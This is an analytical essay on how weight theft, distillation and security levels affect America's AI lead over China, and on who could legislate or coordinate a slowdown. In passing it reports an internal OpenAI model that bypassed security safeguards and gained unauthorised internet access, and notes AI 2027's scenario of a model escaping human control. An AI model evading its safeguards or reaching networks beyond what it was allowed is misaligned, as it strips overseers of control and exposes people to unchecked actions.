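Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that better research methods halved the compute needed to reach the same performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress in methods has the same effect as having 2.8 times as many chips. A company with 3.5 times its rival's compute and methods a year ahead therefore has an advantage equivalent to about ten times the compute. If its methods leak to the rival, that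 advantage falls to 3.5 times. Theft of its model weights would do some of the same damage, because weights reveal part of how the developer made the model.

Distillation passes on less than theft does, because a student model can pick up selected skills but not everything its teacher can do. Its developer also still needs advanced chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

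A rival that only distils can therefore get close to the leader but will struggle to pass it, whereas one that steals the weights starts from the leader's own model and could move ahead with any further progress.

### What a theft does to the arithmetic

After a theft, the lead is whatever progress the leader has made since it finished the stolen model. Say it finished that model a months ago and moves at s times the rival's speed. The lead, in months of the rival's work, falls to

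s × a

unless it was already smaller. After another P months it has grown to s × a + (s − 1) × P, and the next theft takes it back to s × a. Repeated thefts therefore cap the lead, however long the race goes on. If the leader is 1.9 times as fast as its rival and loses a two-month-old model once a year, its lead swings between 3.8 and 14.6 months. If it has slowed to the rival's pace, its lead stays at two months.

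The table shows how a single theft changes a six-month lead. It assumes that the stolen model is two months old and that the leader has kept progressing at the same speed since finishing it.

| Leader's speed (rival = 1) | Lead just after the theft | Lead a year later | Lead a year later without the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.8 months | 14.6 months | 16.8 months |
| 1 | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |
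| 0.5 | 1 month | 5 months behind | Level |
| 0 (full stop) | None | 12 months behind | 6 months behind |

The theft costs the fast leader 2.2 months, the one at the rival's pace 4 months, and the one that has stopped all 6.

The table leaves out how much a stolen model would speed up the rival's research. If the rival became 25 percent faster, a leader that had been matching its old pace would start losing three months of lead a year. On the other hand, the table assumes that the rival can use the model immediately and has enough chips to run it.

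It also matters whether the leader notices a theft, because if it doesn't, it could keep holding back after its lead is gone. If it stops for six months and China takes its best model on the first day, China could be six months ahead by the end. In a 2025 poll, ten security professionals gave an average estimate of 47 percent for the chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027.

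A thief can also choose which company to steal from. If several American companies are within a month of each other in AI progress, stealing from the least secure one is almost as good as stealing from the most advanced. Protecting the national lead therefore requires securing all of them, including any that don't take part in the slowdown.

### The theft of Agent-2

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model than Agent-1, and they steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

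OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy is probably very recent, and most of the six-month lead disappears. But the copy soon becomes outdated, because in March OpenBrain builds Agent-3 using major algorithmic advances that Agent-2 helped it find.

In *Security Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on security, Dean (2025) gives the leading project a research multiplier of 5 in April and 25 in August, and gives DeepCent, the Chinese project, 4 and 10. DeepCent therefore nearly keeps up in the spring but falls back in the summer, when it is two months behind. It is short of compute, and Kokotajlo and colleagues add that its chips are worse on average and of several kinds, which makes them harder to use together.

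DeepCent would probably be further behind without the one spy who remains at OpenBrain after the government introduces security clearances. The spy passes on research methods until the summer, when American investigators wiretapping employees find the leak. From then on China has to train its own models, but it already knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has a two-month lead to spend on safety in October, most of which it regained by outpacing DeepCent after the theft. If it had slowed to DeepCent's pace in February, it would have had perhaps a few weeks to spend. The example is fictional, including the date of the theft, but it illustrates how a compute advantage can rebuild a lead lost to theft.

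### How well American companies defend their models

RAND introduced its five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million |
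| SL4 | State-backed groups in their standard operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

A Chinese attempt to steal the best American model would presumably be a top-priority operation, which only SL5 is meant to stop. SL4 would still make theft harder and slower.

Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights, partly because about 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights, and thought Google might be at level 3. In *Security*, a talk given after AI 2027 came out, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also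 puts most of them at level 2 or 3. In October 2026, Parrack still judged that the companies weren't on track to stop a state attacker.

That is roughly what the scenario predicted. Dean forecast that security for OpenBrain's weights would reach level 3 at the end of 2026, level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December 2027, with the later steps depending on a large government effort.

People who work on AI security are pessimistic. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and only two disagreed. The poll is two years old, though, and people who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most.

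Methods are even harder to protect than weights, which take up terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers. An important idea may fit in a kilobyte, and hundreds of people may know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts worried that attackers at every level could exploit human weaknesses, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or among friends. Deliberate theft happens too. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

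Dean assumes that in 2024 about 0.5 percent of the staff with access to recent secrets leak them, similar to the rate of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a team of 200 would contain one leaker on average. In the scenario, OpenBrain stops these leaks only when AI has taken over enough of the research that the company can cut the number of people with access from about 2,000 to 100.

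### What SL5 would cost

Dean expects that moving from SL3 to SL5 for weights would take about 12 months, even as a top government priority. According to the forum post, it could take five years of research and development. At the 2024 workshop, only 6 of the 27 respondents thought the government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion. No one has done this yet, so these figures are guesses, but they all suggest it would take longer than a six-month lead would allow, even if development stopped completely.

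Changing how a company works may be harder than finding the money. To protect research methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on whom researchers may talk to and where they may travel. The main principle is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only part of the work. This slows research because people can't easily build on ideas they aren't allowed to hear about. Levels 1 to 3 are much cheaper, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers could start on them today.

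It is unclear how much SL5 would slow research. In AI 2027, restricting the data centres' connections makes the weights much harder to steal while slowing research fairly little, and losing staff matters less because AIs do most of the work. Losing staff would slow a company more if it still depended on its human researchers.

Tighter security would also hinder some safety work. OpenBrain's new clearance rules push out people who sympathise with AI safety, because the company fears they might become whistleblowers. Later it needs several dozen outside researchers to help examine Agent-4. A company that had sealed itself off against spies would find it harder to bring in such people quickly, or to give outside evaluators the access Amodei wants.

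Companies also have little reason to accept these costs on their own. In the 2024 poll, 17 of 27 respondents agreed that no company would reach SL5 without both legal pressure and government help.

### The September advisory

Distillation doesn't require breaking into a data centre, and there is far more public evidence of it than of stolen weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew. They write that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes frontier models much quicker and cheaper to develop. They also call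 DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

The advisory names companies and models in unusual detail, but it is careless in places. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chinese officials had been milder in private talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that they defended the technique and made no concrete commitments, but said they were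 open to acting against real theft of intellectual property.

Distillation is legal and common, as China says, but the United States objects to its scale and to companies evading the restrictions that developers place on their models. Whether distillation is legal hardly affects the length of the lead, since a distilled skill is just as useful either way.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources have an obvious side in the dispute.

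More independent observers mostly lean towards the second view. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese developers also publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. When US officials accused Moonshot in July over its Kimi K3 model, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The agencies have since asserted that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI also accused the company of wide-scale distillation at the end of September, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

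The amount of distillation doesn't seem to determine how good a model is. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* discusses Anthropic's figures for an earlier set of campaigns, in which MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges with Claude and Moonshot made 3.4 million. Yet Moonshot now has China's best open-weight model. According to the same article, DeepSeek's much smaller use of Claude should have a negligible effect on its next model.

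Still, companies with far fewer chips stay close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation is probably a substantial part of how they keep up, but nobody has shown that it is most of the explanation.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, focus on what would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, spying and distillation. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable.

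Anyone who attributes most of China's progress to distillation should fear an American slowdown less, since it would slow China too. By the formula for a rival that copies, a six-month lead allows a 15-month delay if 60 percent of China's speed depends on American progress, but only a seven-and-a-half-month delay if the share is 20 percent. Officials who think China is mainly copying and also say the United States can't risk slowing down need another reason, such as the fear that China will soon be able to do without American models.

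CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each American model Chinese developers distil gives them gains that continue after the copying stops, at a time when AI is becoming good enough to speed up AI research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is more hopeful. He has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

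The effect of a slowdown on distillation would also depend on whether the leading company keeps selling its best model. Outsiders can't distil a model that the company keeps to itself while it works on safety. But if the company sells the model for a year without improving it, Chinese developers have a year to distil it.

### Secure first, or slow down to secure

One conclusion is that the United States should secure its lead before using any of it to slow down, since a leader that stops with its model weights unprotected can lose all of it in a single theft. This fits Anthropic's proposals in May for lengthening the lead and Aschenbrenner's emphasis on security.

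A country that keeps developing AI at full speed while it waits for full security may have dangerous AI before it can protect it from theft. In AI 2027's race ending, the security of OpenBrain's weights reaches level 5 in December 2027, about the last month in which humans could have kept control.

Parrack draws the opposite conclusion. He wants to slow down partly to gain time for security, because he thinks an unsecured lead is illusory. Theft would also leave the American advantage in chips intact.

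Another argument for slowing is that security holds a company back less when it isn't trying to go as fast as possible. Suppose strict security slows research by 10 percent. A leader working at 1.9 times its rival's speed would lose 2.3 months of progress a year, slightly more than the 2.2 months it would lose to the theft in the table, so it may well decide to risk the theft. A leader deliberately working at about half speed could use some of its spare compute to make up the same loss, and would have strict security with almost no further delay.

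Slowing down moderately while raising security seems better than either extreme. If the United States only slows to China's pace, a theft in the meantime sets it back about two months more than it would at full speed, which is bad but survivable. Companies could raise their defences to SL3 and restrict the data centres' connections without waiting for a full SL5 programme. Research methods will take longest to protect, but they are worth less to a rival that is short of chips.

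A complete stop should wait until the model weights are reasonably safe from theft, unless the company's own AI has become too dangerous to keep developing. In that case even a large risk of theft may be acceptable, though a stolen copy would be just as dangerous in China. OpenBrain faces this problem with Agent-4. By the time it has to stop, its security is far better than any American company's was in 2025, but only because China had already stolen from it once.

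## Who could decide to slow down, and keep to it

Nobody controls the United States' lead over China. The companies that created it compete with each other, and if one slows down alone, an American competitor will overtake it long before China does. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

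### How a close race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

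A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Say that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team is Δ ahead of the second. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ / e. In equilibrium, the leader's safety is therefore

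s = Δ / e if Δ is less than e, and 1 otherwise.

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by taking more risk and overtaking it.

One unit of capability in this model is the head start that would pay for complete safety. If that takes twelve months, the formula gives these results:

| Lead over the nearest rival | Δ | Chance of a safe AI if e = 1 | Chance of a safe AI if e = 0.5 |
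|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.08 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 12 months | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A company one month ahead of its nearest American competitor is in the first row of the table, even if China is six months behind. If the American companies acted together, they would be in the third row, and with e = 1 their chance of building a safe AI would rise from 8 to 50 percent without any new safety research.

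Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are then usually closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, those figures would be 50 and 80 percent.

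That result seems to count against outside evaluators who publish what each company can do. But evaluators can also confirm how careful a company is, whereas no team in the model can make a promise that others can check. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams with more trust in each other could agree to leave the equilibrium. The model also assumes that all teams agree on how dangerous the AI is, which is optimistic because a real company that thinks the danger is imaginary would cut precautions more readily.

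### One company alone

Anthropic once committed to pausing regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped those commitments in February 2026, and critics brought up the decision again in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. The model was due in October but fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

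So a company can act against its commercial interest when it faces a specific bad result. A promise to do so in a future situation is easier to drop. Of OpenAI's two decisions, the delay in training slows the race more because it holds back the next generation of models.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next generation of models too. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. No incident prompted the delay. Constantin reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who moved earlier.

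A six-week delay would use up about 70 percent of a company's two-month lead over a domestic competitor. It needn't reduce the United States' lead over China, because other American companies are still advancing their models. The day before Amodei's announcement, for example, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors.

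The cost of such a wait depends on how much better the new model is. If it makes research m times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days loses

W × (1 − 1 / m)

days of work at the new speed. With m = 1.2, a 14-day wait costs about two days and a 90-day wait 15. With m = 2, they cost 7 and 45. The rule is therefore cheap while progress is ordinary and gets expensive as AI starts to run away, which is a sensible design. It also limits how often a new model can help build the next one. But 14 days would still allow 26 rounds a year, while 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six. Anthropic's version hardly limits anything yet, though Amodei says it may grow longer.

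Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls all these steps experiments and not permanent commitments. After February, that is at least candid.

Amodei hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's responsible practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top." He says that when a recruit picks Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the race model, careful companies would then win back some of the speed they lose to precautions. If they won back a quarter of it, a leader whose margin allowed 25 percent safety could reach 33 percent. That gain is worth having, but it doesn't replace a longer lead. Amodei also admits that this strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

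### The companies together

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on 12 September, the day he published them. As described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), their replies contain no speed limit and no date. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to start work. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went a little further by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

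Even this got the companies sued. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a case in California on 18 September on behalf of all paying users. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They object to private agreement between competitors, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

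Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

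Antitrust specialists are nearly as unenthusiastic about an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them how the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety. Most thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from collusion, but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department could, for example, issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether the department intends to challenge their plan. Such a letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

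One specialist doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and they lost.

If that reading is right, companies can probably share test methods and incident reports, since neither restricts what they sell. Agreeing on the speed of progress is much riskier, and it is the kind of cooperation that would use up the lead. A legal limit avoids this risk because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

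### The president

In the scenario AI 2027, the president merges the American AI projects under the Defense Production Act. The real Act lets a president require companies to fill defence orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could try to use these powers to move compute out of capabilities research. But Congress wrote the Act to get companies to produce more, so an order to produce less would be unusual and probably end up in court. The 1952 precedent is discouraging, as the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it.

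The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Section 708, a less famous part of the Act, seems to fit a joint slowdown better. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors once he finds a possible direct threat to national defence, and it gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust suits. That is close to the waiver Amodei wants, without a new law. No one has tested whether a slowdown would count as helping national defence, and a president who wants to stay ahead of China above all else is unlikely to argue that it would.

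So far Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework for evaluating advanced models. The White House finished it by August but wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies can choose whether to take part. The administration has since become more demanding. Its new AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

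These measures would help a president who wanted to slow the industry down, because he would know more about what the companies were doing. They don't themselves limit how fast a company may improve its models.

### Congress

Congress could set such a limit, and one of the three main bills now before it would allow this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

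| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards, and power to block a model | Approval before release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal standards |
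| Limits on the pace of progress | Yes | Not directly | Not directly |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors announced it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Inputs would presumably include compute, so CAISI could impose something like Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

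Most of this would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law, three times the six-month working figure for the American lead. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, and models will handle tasks 32 times as long. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, though.

None of the three is close to passing. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act had more Republican support when it began in July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes its original aim as uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place,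 and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, isn't formally a sponsor. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for such a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Going by Parekh's summary, they are:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
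2. The government or licensed third parties test models, and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Once models reach certain capability thresholds, companies can't train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

The last two would slow all the leading American AI companies at once, so none would fall behind the others by being careful. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

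This is considerably stronger than what his company was circulating in October. A leaked Anthropic draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Amodei may have changed his mind in six weeks, or the essay may describe his ideal while the draft describes what Anthropic would settle for. The bill Anthropic supports next year will be better evidence of the company's position than either document.

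### Whether the industry should set its own pace

Karpf thinks it shouldn't. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. The policy change in February gives his view some support.

Karpf objects that embedded evaluators would do much the same work as Anthropic's staff, at desks in the same building. If they earn far less, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually, and if they earn as much, he argues that the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

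Advocacy groups made a similar demand in a letter to the Senate four days after Amodei's first essay. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

Amodei agrees with much of this in principle. Besides the mandatory evaluators he asked for in his September essay, he now wants officials to be able to stop a training run. The remaining dispute is over what to do until a law exists. Voluntary steps seem clearly better than nothing, provided they don't become a reason to put off the law. Karpf and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggest a different stopgap, in which the agency could use its existing powers more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

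The objection is right that the government should have the final say, but that authority doesn't guarantee a slowdown. A government that wants full speed would use it to keep the industry racing. In that case, a few cautious companies may be the only ones slowing down, and they can spend only their own leads.

### Keeping to the decision

Whoever decides to slow down will have to keep choosing to do so. Suppose a government stops development for six months and reviews the decision every month, with a 90 percent chance of continuing the stop each time. The stop has to pass five reviews to last the full six months, so its chance of doing so is 59 percent. A twelve-month stop, with eleven reviews, has a 31 percent chance.

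The real odds would get worse as the rival catches up and the lead shrinks. In the race model, if e = 1 and complete safety takes twelve months, a leader six months ahead has time for 50 percent safety. After a three-month pause it has time for only 25 percent, and with one month of lead left, only 8 percent. The pressure to abandon the pause is therefore strongest near the end, when the safety team may be close to finishing.

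Congress could reduce this problem by setting a fixed term, so that officials would have to vote to end the slowdown early but not to continue it. That matters when opinion is evenly split, as in AI 2027, where a difference of two votes on a committee of ten leads to different endings. But a fixed term could keep the slowdown in place after China had stolen the best US model. A sensible law would need an exception for that case, and opponents of the slowdown would try to use it.

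Evidence about the AI itself may not settle the argument. Suppose a committee puts the chance that its model is misaligned at 20 percent, then finds a warning sign that appears in 80 percent of misaligned models and 30 percent of aligned ones. The chance rises to 40 percent. Members who want to continue can correctly say that the model is probably fine, and those who want to stop can correctly say that the danger has doubled.

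When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under an emergency halting power, officials need a reason to stop, so development continues. Amodei's fifth principle puts the burden on the company, which can't go past a threshold until it shows that its safety work has kept up. This rule is much better for a country that means to spend part of its lead on safety, though it depends on tests that the AI can't recognise as tests.

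Somebody also has to judge when the lead has run out. Current estimates of the lead range from three to nine months. An official who wants to keep one month in reserve could stop development for two months on the lowest estimate and for eight on the highest. Evaluators inside American companies can't tell which estimate is right, because they see only the American side. Intelligence agencies are better placed to find out what China has, but they aren't the ones testing American models. Whoever makes the decision needs both kinds of information.

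The hardest case is a lead that runs out before the safety work is done. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't say what should happen if the safety work is unfinished and China is a month away. The draft SAFE AI Act would leave that choice largely to the Commerce Department, and so to a secretary the president can dismiss.
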